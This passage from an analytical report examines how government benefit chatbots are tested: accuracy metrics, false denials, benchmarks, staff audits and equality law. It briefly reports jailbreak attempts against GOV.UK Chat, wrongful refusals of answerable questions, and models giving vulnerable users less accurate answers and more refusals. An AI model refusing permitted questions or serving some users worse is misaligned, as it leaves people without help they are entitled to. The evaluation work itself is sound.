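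The Danish prototype includes this confirmation step. It also shows the user how it interpreted each reply. For example, if it asks whether the user lives with the infected person and the user answers "No way, it is my neighbor", it displays "no". The user can click to correct a misinterpretation.

Chalkidis and colleagues have not yet tested the prototype with real users. *Confidently Wrong*, a company paper, offers some evidence for a related design, in which language models draft the rules and a program applies them. On 949 cases from an independent legal benchmark, that system was significantly more accurate than each of three leading models. It also matched all 225 scenarios in the company's own test, as expected, because its rules encoded the same specification as the test.

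A program that computes Ruth's eligibility is built to evaluate her case, so an agency that uses one can't plausibly argue that it only provides general information. In the EU, the program would also more clearly be high-risk under the AI Act. But the agency can show exactly which rule and which facts produced the result.

### Where coded rules stop

Somebody has to write the code and keep it current. Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code* reports experiments on two American programmes, food assistance (SNAP) and Medicaid, whose rules are scattered across long documents and differ between states. One state official described updating the code in older systems as "a scramble". The researchers found that language models could help turn policy into code, but that complex rules still needed outside knowledge and human review. Current models would almost certainly write better code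 than the 2024 models used in the experiments, but lawyers would still have to confirm that the code matches the law.

That review is harder if lawyers can't read what they are approving. According to Chalkidis and colleagues, DCR graphs become difficult to follow beyond 20 to 30 steps, and the guideline for disabled students' grants alone runs to 21 pages. Coders also need a consistent vocabulary, so that "household" means the same thing in rules that share a legal definition and something different in rules that don't. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025), which checks welfare decisions against coded law, describes building such a vocabulary as a major challenge.

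A mistake in the code affects everyone the code covers. Australia's Robodebt scheme calculated welfare debts by spreading people's annual income evenly across fortnights. It applied this formula consistently, but the formula was wrong for anyone with irregular earnings. In 2019 the government conceded in court that it had no proper legal basis for a debt calculated this way.

Some legal terms are hard to code because their meaning depends on the circumstances. Suppose the heating grant also required "reasonable efforts" to find a cheaper energy supplier. A program could ask Ruth whether her efforts were reasonable, but she would then be deciding a legal question about her own case. If a language model decided it instead, the uncertainty that the code was meant to remove would return. It would be better for the program to ask what she did, record her answer and leave the judgement to an official.

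Discretion raises a similar difficulty. If officials may accept a late claim for good cause, the program should tell Ruth that the normal deadline has passed but officials can make exceptions, and that she should apply now and give her reasons. An agency that coded the deadline as absolute would in practice remove discretion that the legislature had granted. English courts can set aside decisions made under such a rigid policy.

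The most persistent problem is turning ordinary speech into legal facts. Ruth "brings home" £1,800, which probably means her pay after tax, but the rule may count income before tax and include her partner's. Her son is disabled, but he may not receive a disability benefit, or he may live mainly with his father. The rule engine can reject a word where it needs an amount, but it accepts any plausible amount, even the wrong one. In the Danish prototype, the model that interprets users' words doesn't output a confidence level, so the software can't single out doubtful readings for an extra check.

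A precisely worded confirmation screen can catch many of these mistakes, as it can with an agent that fills in forms. Ruth is more likely to stop and correct "Total household income before tax, including your partner's: £1,800 a month" than "Income: £1,800", which is easy to confirm without thinking.

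## Testing accuracy and deciding how much error is acceptable

Careful retrieval and coded rules reduce a chatbot's mistakes but don't eliminate them, so an agency still has to find out how many remain and how much harm they do. Suppose staff ask the heating-grant chatbot 1,000 questions and judge 900 answers correct, which is 90% accuracy. The harm depends on what is wrong with the other 100 answers. If they merely lack a link to the application form, most people will find the form anyway, but if they tell eligible people that they don't qualify, many will never apply.

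### Five measures

Assume that Ruth's son lives with her and receives a disability benefit, so she qualifies for the grant despite her income of £1,800 a month. The chatbot could still fail her in several ways.

| Measure | What testers count | A failure in Ruth's case |
|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | The share of claims, or of whole answers, that are true | The reply gives the income limit as £1,200 |
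| Completeness | The share of the facts she needs that the answer contains | The reply gives the £1,500 limit but not the exception |
| Grounding | The share of claims that the retrieved official text supports | The reply promises payment in two weeks, which no retrieved page mentions |
| Answer rate | The share of in-scope questions that receive an answer | The chatbot declines her question |
| Wrongful refusal | The share of answerable questions that the chatbot declines | The chatbot declines although its guidance covers her case |

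If a chatbot declines a question that the official pages don't cover, its answer rate falls, but the refusal is not wrongful. A wrongful refusal also differs from a false denial, in which the chatbot tells an eligible person that they do not qualify. Ruth knows after a refusal that she still needs an answer, but after a false denial she thinks she has one.

Accuracy and answer rate should be considered together, because a chatbot can improve one at the expense of the other. If it answers 95 of 100 questions and gets 81 right, its accuracy is 85%. If it then declines the 15 hardest of those 95 and gets 76 of the remaining 80 right, its accuracy rises to 95%. Five fewer people get a correct answer, but ten fewer get a wrong one. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm the wrong answers did.

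Grounding shows whether an answer matches its sources, not whether those sources are right. Gounder (2026) points out in *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions* that the site's health answers cite agencies run by Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. If one of those agencies published a false claim, an answer that repeated it would be grounded but wrong. Testers therefore need reference answers from outside the chatbot's index. For questions about a benefit, lawyers can write these answers from the statute.

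### Why one overall score misleads

Some researchers combine accuracy and completeness in one number. For the Open Data Institute, a London non-profit, Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026), in *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, used a language model to split each answer into separate claims and check them against a reference answer. Precision is the share of the answer's claims that the reference supports. Recall is the number of supported claims divided by the number of facts in the reference, up to a maximum of 1. The final score, F1, is the harmonic mean of the two:

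F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose the reference answer for Ruth contains five facts: the income limit, the exception for disability benefits, how to apply, how long a decision takes and how the agency pays. One reply gets four of these right but says a decision takes eight weeks when it takes four. Another omits the exception and tells Ruth that she does not qualify, but gets the other four facts right. Each reply makes five claims, four of which match facts in the reference, so its precision, recall and F1 are all 0.8. Yet the second reply could keep Ruth from getting the grant, while the first might just make her impatient.

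Testers can instead weight errors by the harm they cause. In the hypothetical comparison below, each chatbot answers 1,000 questions, and one false denial counts as much as 50 minor errors.

| Chatbot | Minor errors | False denials | Overall accuracy | Weighted errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98 | 2 | 90% | 198 |
| B | 40 | 20 | 94% | 1,040 |

Chatbot B has the better accuracy score but more than five times the weighted errors. The weight of 50 is arbitrary, though, and under any weighted total, an agency could offset somebody's lost benefit by fixing enough broken links. Agencies would do better to report false denials separately and set their own limit for them. An average can also hide worse answers on particular subjects, or for particular languages and groups.

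The limit on false denials also needs a clear denominator. Suppose 1,000 people ask whether they can get the grant, and 600 of them are eligible. The chatbot says "no" to 30 of those 600 and to 370 of the other 400. It has falsely denied 3% of everyone who asked, 5% of the eligible people, and 7.5% of the people it told "no". The 5% figure is the best one for comparing chatbots because it is the only one that doesn't depend on how many ineligible people ask. The 7.5% figure is more useful to someone who has received a "no" and wonders whether to believe it.

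### What GOV.UK Chat's 90% means

GDS reported in March 2026 that GOV.UK Chat's accuracy had risen from 76% in its earliest benchmark to 90% across all topics. Subject experts and automated tools scored the answers, counting one as accurate only if it met every standard for content published on GOV.UK. Because that test is strict, some of the remaining 10% were probably harmless. Many were partial answers, though, and some of these may have been harmful. An answer that gives Ruth the income limit without the exception, for example, could put her off applying. The published figures do not separate false denials from smaller faults.

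GDS credits the improvement to its data scientists and to better language models. It does not say whether both scores come from the same set of questions, so part of the rise could be due to easier questions in the later test.

In its app pilot, GDS reviewed the answers to 1,338 in-scope questions. If the 90% comes from that review, which GDS does not state outright, anyone can estimate its margin of error:

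1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 1,338) ≈ 0.016

The margin of error is about 1.6 percentage points, so the true rate for similar questions probably lies between 88.4% and 91.6%. This range accounts only for random variation in the sample, not for marking mistakes or for new users who ask harder questions than the volunteers did.

The formula also assumes that the answers are independent. The pilot had only 641 users, many of whom asked several questions, and questions about the same benefit can fail for the same reason. If the questions fell into topics of 20 questions each, with a modest correlation of 0.1 between answers on the same topic, the margin would grow by a factor of √(1 + 19 × 0.1), or about 1.7, to 2.7 points.

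If the 90% accuracy figure covers only the questions the chatbot answered, and it answers 88% of in-scope questions, then about 79 of every 100 in-scope questions receive an accurate answer, nine receive an inaccurate one and 12 receive none. At GOV.UK Chat's early traffic of roughly 300 questions a day, that is fewer than 30 inaccurate answers a day. A service with the same accuracy that gave 10,000 answers a day would give 1,000 inaccurate ones.

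In a follow-up survey, 73% of app users found the chatbot useful and 64% were satisfied with it. These figures apparently come from 45 responses, which would give the 73% figure a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. Satisfaction is also a poor measure of accuracy. The woman in Leeds might have rated her answer highly because it was quick, clear and easy to believe.

### Two benchmarks of language models

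GDS says GOV.UK Chat scores higher on government questions than widely used consumer AI assistants, but its post gives no figures for those assistants. Two 2026 benchmarks give some idea of how general-purpose models perform.

Majithia and colleagues collected 2,781 GOV.UK pages and had a language model use them to write 22,066 questions with reference answers, imitating the way people ask for help in online forums. Three people checked a sample of 100 question-answer pairs. The researchers then tested 11 models without web search, some on only 500 questions and others on up to 7,355.

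The models' average F1 scores ranged from 0.75 to 0.87 when they were given no sample answers first. Their median scores were higher because a minority of very poor answers pulled the averages down. ChatGPT 5.2, for example, had a median of 0.96 but an average of 0.81. Users can't tell whether an answer is one of the poor ones, so this unevenness may matter more than the average.

The models also almost never declined to answer. The highest refusal rate was 1.4%, and one model answered every question. The researchers counted a reply as a refusal even if it only corrected a mistaken assumption in the question. That choice is debatable, because a person who wrongly believes that savings rule them out of Attendance Allowance needs that correction.

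The study measures what models retain from training, so it provides little evidence about chatbots that retrieve official pages before answering. The answers were also graded by Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that was itself being tested. The results still suggest that an agency can't rely on a model to detect when it lacks an answer, and has to build the software to decline those questions and test that it does.

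The second benchmark is closer to a modern service because the models it tested could search the web. *CIVI* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, September 2026) tested ten models on 4,097 questions about public services in Canada, the United States and Australia. A language model wrote the questions from 576 official pages, and two researchers checked every one. Each question had eight options, one or more of them correct, and a model scored only if it chose all the correct options and no others.

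Gemini 3.1 Pro did best with 78.3%, and the weakest model scored 45.5%. Five volunteers with a search engine and unlimited time averaged 92.7% on 150 of the questions, compared with 77.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

All-or-nothing marking suits eligibility rules fairly well, since somebody who meets three of four conditions usually gets nothing. But it gives a model that finds three of four correct options the same zero as one that finds none. A live chatbot doesn't work from a list of options, and it can ask the user questions. The volunteers, recruited through personal contacts, were probably more patient than most people who look up a benefit. Newer models would very likely score higher, so the benchmark is now more useful for its account of why models fail than for its scores.

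To find the causes, Liu and colleagues gave each model the correct official page for every question it had failed, then asked again. The models still got between 2.3% and 4.8% of these questions wrong. For the rest, the researchers checked the search records. On average, retrieval problems accounted for 72.1% of a model's failures. The model had not searched in 34.5% of failures, and had searched but not found the right page in another 37.6%. In most of the others, it had found the page and still answered wrongly. A model can also answer correctly by chance on a second attempt, which would make retrieval look somewhat more important than it is.

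An agency whose RAG software searches before every answer avoids errors caused by a model not looking anything up, but the search can still miss the right page. This risk may be greater for a council than for a national department, because the models averaged 65.6% on federal questions and 56.7% on local ones. The local questions also tested whether a model could find a page on the open web, and a council can make that task easier by indexing its own pages.

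### What small tests can show

Gounder, a doctor and CBS News medical correspondent, asked America.gov 37 health questions just after its launch and found both right and wrong answers. A test this small can reveal faults, but it can't show that a chatbot is safe. Even if all 37 answers had been right, the true error rate could still be almost 8%. Gounder also chose subjects such as autism and vaccines, where official advice is politically contested, so her results would not give an error rate for questions about pensions or passports.

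A chatbot can also give different replies to the same question. *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020* (Lotz, 2026) reported, the day after America.gov launched, that it answered some people who asked about the 2020 election and refused others. A tester who asked only once could have reported either result, so testers should ask each question several times. They should also record the date and the version of the system, and test again after every significant change, since America.gov's replies on political subjects changed soon after its launch.

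Results with no failures are easy to overrate. During its pilots, GDS recorded 508 attempts to jailbreak GOV.UK Chat, and the chatbot's safeguards stopped every one. If the true jailbreak success rate were p, the chance of no successes in 508 independent attempts would be (1 − p)^508. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.6%, so the result can't rule out a true rate of roughly one success in 170 attempts. The attempts were probably not independent, since one person may have tried several versions of the same trick, and staff can count only the attempts they recognise.

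The smallest test among these studies was of Charlie, the Canada Revenue Agency's chatbot. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* (2025) reports that Charlie answered two of six tax questions accurately, while other publicly available AI tools answered five. If the six were a random sample, Charlie's true accuracy could be anywhere from about 4% to 78%. The auditors had good reason to criticise Charlie for failing four ordinary questions, but the test was too small to establish an accuracy rate of 33%.

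It also applies only to Charlie. CFJC Today's *AI experts say CRA must fix human responses before pursuing AI* (2025) describes Charlie as rule-based, unlike the agency's newer chatbot, which uses generative AI. The auditors' six questions don't measure how well the newer chatbot works. The Canada Revenue Agency said in *Standing Committee on Public Accounts (PACP)* (2025) that it would expand that chatbot from 6,000 to more than 18,000 web pages by early November 2025.

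### How accurate are staff?

The same Canadian audit gives unusually detailed evidence about human advice. Between February and May 2025, auditors phoned the agency's contact centres 167 times and asked up to five general questions per call. They also reviewed 153 recordings of real calls, 51 in each of three subject areas.

| Subject | Test calls: accurate | Test calls: complete | Real calls, general questions: accurate | Real calls, account questions: accurate |
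|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual taxes | 17% | 17% | 50% | 93% |
| Benefits | 56% | 33% | 89% | 98% |
| Business taxes | 54% | 31% | 80% | 71% |

The 17% figure attracted the most attention, but it covers only the auditors' own questions about individual taxes. All of the auditors' questions were about general tax matters, compared with only about 20% of the real calls that staff answered. Many callers wanted help with their online account. The figures for general questions in the recordings are also rough, because they probably depend on only ten or so calls per subject.

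The results also depended on who evaluated the answers. The agency had reported accuracy and quality rates above 87% since 2019. The Auditor General checked a sample of the agency's own evaluations of business calls, in which the agency had rated every call accurate and complete. The auditors agreed that 90% were accurate but found only 50% complete. In one case, the agency's evaluator had marked a call accurate after assessing only one answer, although the others were wrong. An agency that evaluates its own chatbot could easily make the same mistakes, especially if a reply contains one correct paragraph and one false sentence.

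American staff did better in a June 2026 audit of IRS phone lines. For the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration's *Taxpayers Continue to Experience Customer Service Issues* (2026), auditors listened to 200 of nearly 3.8 million recorded calls. They found poor service in 52 calls (26%), but most of the problems were dropped calls, failed transfers and long holds rather than inaccurate information. They found only 14 instances of inaccurate information, in at most 7% of the sampled calls.

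Even that 7% includes calls in which staff asked too few questions or transferred the caller to the wrong department. The auditors also sampled small phone lines more heavily than large ones, so the figure is only a rough guide to IRS calls as a whole. The five lines in the audit dealt mostly with debts, accounts and identity theft. Staff could look up the caller's file, which GOV.UK Chat can't do, but they faced questions the chatbot doesn't try to answer.

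The comparison should also include people who never reach anyone. In 2024–25, about 10.4 million of the 32.2 million calls to the Canadian contact centres reached an agent, after an average wait of 31 minutes. IRS staff answered about 28 million of 68 million call attempts in the 2025 fiscal year. As a rough illustration, a phone line that answers 40 of 100 calls, 93% of them correctly, gives 37 correct answers. A chatbot with GDS's reported figures would give about 79. But callers can try again, and people who only get a busy signal aren't misled into giving up a benefit.

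### Finding rare but serious errors

Suppose one answer in every 1,000 is a false denial. At 10,000 answers a day, ten people a day would receive one. A random sample of 1,338 answers would still have about a 26% chance of containing none (0.999^1,338 ≈ 0.26). To find such errors reliably, testers should sample the answers that say "no" separately and at a much higher rate.

If a random sample of denials contains no false ones, the true rate of false denials could still be as high as about 3 divided by the sample size, at 95% confidence. An agency therefore needs about 300 denials without a mistake to show that fewer than 1% are false, and about 3,000 to show that fewer than 0.1% are. An ordinary sample of answers contains far fewer denials. If 5% of GOV.UK Chat's answers were denials, 1,338 answers would include about 67. Even if all 67 were correct, the true rate of false denials could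 exceed 4%.

Testers can write some cases themselves rather than wait for real users to supply them all. For the heating grant, they could set Ruth's income at £1,499, £1,500 and £1,501 and try each amount with and without a disability benefit in the household. They could also move her son to his father's home or leave out his benefit. Such cases help testers find faults around limits and exceptions. They don't show how often real users will meet those faults, so the agency also needs a random sample of real questions.

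Checking thousands of answers by hand is expensive, and agencies will want a language model to do some of the marking. Automated marking works less well for rare errors. Suppose 10 of 1,000 denials are false, and the automated marker catches eight of them but also flags 5% of the correct denials. It will flag about 58 denials, only eight of which are false. This is still useful if a person reviews all 58, but an agency that published the marker's count would report almost six times as many false denials as there were. The agency should also have people check a sample of the answers that the marker passed, or it will never learn about the two false denials that the marker missed.

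### When one mistake reaches everyone

If clerks independently gave the wrong deadline in 10% of calls, Nora would hear a wrong deadline twice in a row only 1% of the time. A chatbot that relies on an outdated page will probably repeat the same wrong deadline whenever she asks, and she could easily take the repetition as confirmation.

A chatbot with 90% accuracy might give everyone a one-in-ten chance of a wrong answer. It might instead answer correctly on 900 of 1,000 equally popular topics and always give wrong answers to people who ask about the other 100. Because the average doesn't distinguish between these cases, agencies should publish accuracy by topic, at least for the benefits where a mistake does the most harm.

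Some chatbot errors appear only when a person words the question in a certain way, or when the model happens to produce a different reply. Testers can distinguish these from consistent errors by asking the same question ten times in different words. If the chatbot fails all ten, the fault probably lies in a source page, the index or the instructions. If it fails only two, the cause will be harder to find, and somebody who asks once could still get a wrong answer.

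### Choosing a standard

The EU AI Act will require high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, and providers to state that level in their instructions. It sets no percentage, so the agency has to choose one and defend it.

An agency could require its chatbot to be as good as staff, since banning a chatbot that beats the phone line would leave people worse off. But the standard then depends on which staff the agency chooses. If Canada used its auditors' test calls about individual taxes as the benchmark, a chatbot that was wrong 80% of the time would pass. Canada's Taxpayer Bill of Rights also gives taxpayers a right to complete, accurate, clear and timely information, and matching another service that falls short of this doesn't satisfy it. A staff benchmark works best as a minimum, provided that staff and chatbot answer the same questions and the same people mark both.

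Reasonable care, the standard in negligence, depends on how the agency behaved rather than how many errors remained. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), the American judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution with the probability of harm multiplied by its size. Suppose 2% of the chatbot's denials are false, half of the people affected give up, and each of them loses £500. The expected loss is £5 per denial. If a second search for exceptions costs 5p per denial and prevents half of these errors, it saves an expected £2.50 per denial, and an agency would struggle to justify leaving it out.

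This approach adapts well to different stakes, and it gives agencies a reason to measure false denials, since they have to estimate that risk before they can weigh it. But it doesn't set a score that a chatbot must reach to pass an audit.

It is unrealistic to hold every chatbot answer to the "near-zero tolerance for error" that Liu and colleagues say official information has. Their own volunteers, with unlimited time, got about 7% of the questions wrong, and phone staff in both countries also made mistakes. An agency that tried to meet this standard would probably make its chatbot decline so many questions that people would miss out on correct answers too.

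A near-zero standard is much more practical if it applies only to denials, because a chatbot can usually give a partial answer and suggest applying instead. The main drawback is extra applications. In the earlier example, the chatbot told 400 people "no", and 30 of them were eligible. If it had suggested applying and half had done so, the agency would have received 185 applications from ineligible people and 15 from eligible ones. At £20 per application, rejecting the 185 would cost £3,700. If the grant were worth £300, the 15 eligible households would receive £4,500. These sums are fairly close, and the ineligible applicants would also waste some time. For a benefit worth several thousand pounds a year, the case for encouraging people to apply is very strong.

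A sensible policy would combine these standards. Overall, the chatbot should do at least as well as staff on the same questions, and the comparison should include people who get no answer from the chatbot or from staff. Before the chatbot may tell anyone "you do not qualify" for a particular benefit, testers should check about 300 of its denials for that benefit, across varied test cases, and find none that are false. After any confirmed false denial, staff should switch off denials on that topic until they have found the cause. For visas, the agency should apply the same rule to a false "yes".

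Three hundred error-free tests for every benefit would be a lot of work for a small council. It could start by testing the few benefits where wrongly telling people they don't qualify would do the most harm. For the others, the chatbot could explain the rules without saying whether the user meets them.

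## Giving every user the same quality of answer

A chatbot can get 300 denials right in a test written in standard English and still serve many people badly. Suppose Dan, Elena and Tom each have Ruth's income of £1,800 a month and a son at home who receives a disability benefit, so all qualify for the heating grant. Dan words his question a little differently from Ruth, and the chatbot leaves out the exception that covers him. Elena asks in Spanish, and the chatbot also tells her only about the income limit. Tom is blind and can't ask, because his screen reader can't find the button that opens the chat.

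Dan can complain that the agency didn't treat like cases alike. Elena may have a discrimination claim, since people's language often reflects their national origin. Tom's complaint is that he can't use the service at all. An agency has to check for these failures separately, because a chatbot can have one without another. If its answers varied at random, it would serve every ethnic group equally well and still give Ruth and Dan different replies.

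### Treating like cases alike

Dan's complaint is easy to sympathise with but probably the hardest to win in court. In *R (Gallaher Group) v Competition and Markets Authority* (2018), a British regulator had fined several companies and mistakenly assured one of them that it would benefit if any of the others appealed successfully. When some did, the regulator repaid that company. Two companies without such an assurance asked for the same treatment, and the UK Supreme Court refused. It held that equal treatment is not a separate ground for reviewing official action in English law, although courts can strike down irrational differences in treatment. German courts also recognise no right to share in an official's mistake, even though Article 3 of the Basic Law guarantees equality before the law.

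If the chatbot wrongly tells one ineligible household that it qualifies for a grant, other ineligible households can't demand the grant on that basis. If it gives Ruth a correct answer but not Dan, the agency still hasn't made a decision about Dan that he could challenge. Once he applies, he can rely on the grant's own rules and doesn't need to mention Ruth. Consistency is therefore mainly a standard that an agency should set for itself.

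### American law on language and disability

Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars discrimination by race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of Language-Access Requirements for Federally Funded Programs and Federal Agencies* (2025) explains that Title VI binds recipients such as schools and state agencies, but not federal agencies themselves. In 1974 the Supreme Court held that a school district had violated the Title VI regulations by teaching Chinese-speaking children only in English. The Court looked at the effect on the children rather than the district's motives, an approach lawyers call disparate impact. But in 2001 it ruled that private individuals can't bring disparate-impact claims under Title VI. If a state agency's chatbot gave worse answers in Spanish, a Spanish-speaking user would have to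 prove that the agency meant to disadvantage them, or persuade a federal agency to step in.

Federal agencies are now unlikely to enforce disparate-impact rules. A 2025 executive order told them to give such enforcement a low priority. The National Law Review quotes Justice Department guidance from that July, under which only intentional discrimination violates Title VI. The *DHS Notice of Rescission of 2011 Limited English Proficiency Guidance* (2026) withdrew the Department of Homeland Security's advice to funding recipients on serving people who speak little English. Title VI itself still applies, as Quintero Bonilla (2026) points out in *Crece la incertidumbre para millones de inmigrantes*. The attorneys general of Massachusetts and 13 other states say in their *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections* that state and federal civil rights laws also continue to prohibit unjustified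 disparate impacts.

The federal government's own duty to serve people in other languages came mostly from an order President Clinton signed in 2000, which required "meaningful access" for people with limited English. President Trump revoked it in March 2025, though his order doesn't require any agency to change its services. The Department of Justice then announced an effort to "minimize non-essential multilingual services", and Slator's *US DOJ Urges Cuts to ‘Non-Essential Language Services’* reports that the department also backed AI translation. On 12 November 2026, the department issued new guidance that agencies "should strive to operate solely in English", as quoted in Political Wire's *Justice Department Tells Agencies to Move to English-Only* (2026). It is taking comments until 11 January, according to *DOJ Publishes Memo About English as the Official Language* (Williams, 2026).

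America.gov launched with answers in Spanish and French. Removing those languages would probably not violate any general statute, although specific laws require translated voting materials and language access in disaster planning. The Constitution's guarantee of equal protection also binds federal agencies, but it covers only intentional discrimination. State and local agencies should treat a language gap in their chatbots as a legal risk, while for federal agencies it is currently more a question of good service.

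Under the guidance that accompanied Clinton's order, recipients weighed how many people spoke a language, how often those people used the service, how much the service mattered and what translation would cost. These factors probably no longer bind anyone, but they are still a sensible way to choose a chatbot's languages. Translation now costs less because a language model can answer in Spanish for almost nothing, and most of the remaining cost is in checking that the answers are right.

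Tom's position is much stronger than Elena's. Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act bars federal agencies and bodies that receive federal money from discriminating against disabled people, and section 508 requires federal agencies to buy and build technology that disabled people can use. The Americans with Disabilities Act covers state and local governments whether or not they receive federal money. The English-only policy doesn't affect any of these duties.

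### What *Bridges* requires a British authority to find out

Britain's Equality Act 2010 prohibits discrimination on grounds that include race, sex and disability. This includes indirect discrimination, where a practice that looks neutral puts a group at a particular disadvantage and the agency can't justify it. Service providers must make reasonable adjustments for disabled people and plan these in advance, so an agency can't wait for a complaint. When making plans, a public authority must also have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination and advance equality of opportunity, under the public sector equality duty in section 149.

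The leading case on how this duty applies to software is the Court of Appeal's *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales* (2020). South Wales Police had used live facial recognition to compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. Edward Bridges complained that the force had never tried to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The court agreed that this breached the duty, even though nobody had alleged that the software was biased.

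The force made several arguments that an agency might also make about a chatbot. It pointed out that an officer checked every match before anyone acted on it. The judges replied that people make mistakes too, and that the duty concerns how an authority informs itself before and while it uses a system. The force also argued that it was running a trial, but the court thought the duty was, if anything, more important at that stage.

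An officer had looked for bias in the results. Of 290 alerts, 208 were false, and 98.5% of the false ones were for people he classed as white north European. He concluded that he had seen no bias, but he had data only on people who triggered an alert. Without knowing who else had walked past the cameras, he couldn't calculate an error rate for any group. An agency that judges its chatbot by the complaints it receives has the same problem, because Elena won't complain if she doesn't know that Ruth got a better answer.

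An employee of the supplier's corporate group testified that the training images included roughly equal numbers of men and women and a wide range of ethnicities. The manufacturer would not release the details because it considered them commercially sensitive. The court found this refusal understandable but held that it left the force unable to meet its duty, which the force could not delegate. The force had to satisfy itself, "either directly or by way of independent verification", that the software did not have an unacceptable bias.

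Few agencies could obtain a language model's training data either, but they arguably have less excuse than the police did, because they can learn a lot without it. The force deleted the data of almost everyone its cameras scanned, whereas an agency can put the same questions to its chatbot in several languages and compare the answers before launch. Because this test is inexpensive, it fits a duty that requires only reasonable steps.

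*Bridges* does not require equal results. An authority that found a gap between English and Spanish answers, considered it properly and launched anyway might comply with section 149, although it could still face a claim of indirect discrimination. The Act doesn't list language, poverty or poor literacy as protected characteristics. Race includes national origin, so Elena can base an argument on that. If Dan finds it hard to write for reasons other than a disability, the Act may not help him.

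### EU equality law and rights to a language

In the EU, the Race Equality Directive of 2000 prohibits direct and indirect discrimination based on racial or ethnic origin, including in social security and housing. Elena could argue that worse answers in Spanish put people of her ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage, and the agency would then have to show that its practice was an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. She would have to define the group carefully, because the Court of Justice held in *Jyske Finans* (2017) that a person's country of birth does not by itself establish their ethnic origin.

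Article 21 of the EU Charter expressly prohibits discrimination based on language, but it binds national authorities only when they implement EU law. The directive that covers disability, age and religion applies only to work, so for benefits Tom would rely mostly on national law. A 2016 directive requires public bodies to make their websites and apps accessible, and most government chatbots run on a website or app.

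Some countries give people a right to use a particular language with government, so they do not have to prove discrimination. Finland's Language Act lets people use Finnish or Swedish with state authorities, and Canada's Charter gives a similar right to use English or French with federal institutions. If a Canadian federal chatbot answered well in English but badly in French, a user could object on that ground alone.

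### Evidence of unequal answers

The best recent evidence on language comes from *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), a paper from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a non-profit that studies disinformation and extremism. The paper tested six consumer chatbots with 15 ordinary questions about voting in each of ten American states, asked in English and in Spanish. Analysts judged 71% of the English answers accurate and complete, compared with 55% of the Spanish ones.

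About 64% of that gap came from incomplete or unclear answers. People who asked in Spanish more often got the main rule without the deadline, the exception or the alternative form of identification, which is Elena's problem. The Spanish answers were about as long as the English ones, so readers could not have told from the length that anything was missing. On "Can I vote by mail?", the share of good answers fell from 77% in English to 42% in Spanish.

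The gap varied between models. GPT-5.5 scored 7 points lower in Spanish, while Muse Spark and DeepSeek V4 Pro each scored more than 20 points lower. Models did particularly badly when they cited no source, probably because they had not searched. Only a third of those answers were complete, and fewer than a tenth of those in Spanish. Even a government chatbot that always searches official pages may have to match a Spanish question with pages that exist only in English.

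The study did not test any government chatbot. The researchers asked each question once, and they chose states where the rules had recently changed or were in dispute, so the study's percentages are probably worse than typical. All six models did worse in Spanish than in English, and neither asking each question once nor the choice of states obviously explains why.

A service can also be unequal by design. TIGTA's *Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications* (2026), an audit by the Treasury's inspectors for tax administration, examined a scripted IRS chatbot for people who owe tax or haven't filed a return. The English version had a box for typed questions, but the Spanish version offered only a menu. The auditors recommended adding the box to the Spanish version for the sake of "fair and equitable treatment". The IRS agreed and asked its vendor for the change, but the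 official tracker lists the recommendation as open.

The lack of a Spanish box made little difference at the time, because the English one failed on 44 of the 53 terms that the auditors typed into it. The IRS has since said that it corrected the inadequate responses. If so, English speakers now have a box that works better while Spanish speakers may still have none, so repairing one version can widen the gap in service.

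Other research varies what a model knows or can guess about the user. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024), Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara put a short biography before factual questions. The three models they tested tended to answer less accurately when the biography described someone with little education or weak English, and one also declined more of those users' questions. Hofmann and colleagues, in a 2024 *Nature* paper, found that models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs than speakers of standard American English, though that experiment measured judgements about people, not the quality of answers. Both papers tested models that are now old, so they are more useful for deciding what an agency should test than for estimating the size of the effect today.

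*From Values to Benchmarks* (Samson, Gornishka and colleagues, 2026), a study from the City of Amsterdam and its partner universities, compared more than 30 models in Dutch for government use. One benchmark measured whether a model fell back on stereotypes about age or disability when a story was ambiguous. Another had models make hiring decisions and compared the results by gender and country of origin. A model could do well on one characteristic and badly on another. EuroLLM 22B, for instance, scored 0.00 on gender and origin, meaning no measurable bias, but 0.24 on disability, among the worst results in the study.

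Across all the models, cost and bias showed no clear relationship. GPT-4o, for example, cost about 17 times as much per prompt as GPT-4o Mini but had a higher origin bias score (0.09 against 0.02). An agency could use the benchmarks to shortlist models, but it would still have to test the finished chatbot because the benchmarks contain no questions about benefits.

In January 2024 Austria's public employment service launched a careers chatbot built on OpenAI's technology. Users soon reported that it suggested IT to men, and gender studies or hospitality to women with the same qualifications. A few published conversations can't show how often this happened, but the case illustrates a fault that no accuracy test would have caught. Hospitality is a reasonable suggestion for a school leaver, so the fault appears only when someone changes the user's sex, keeps everything else the same and compares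 the two replies.

### Testing two languages with the same questions

Suppose the agency asks its heating-grant chatbot the same 500 questions in English and in Spanish, and bilingual staff mark both sets of answers against the same reference.

| | Right in Spanish | Wrong in Spanish | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right in English | 400 | 60 | 460 |
| Wrong in English | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Total | 420 | 80 | 500 |

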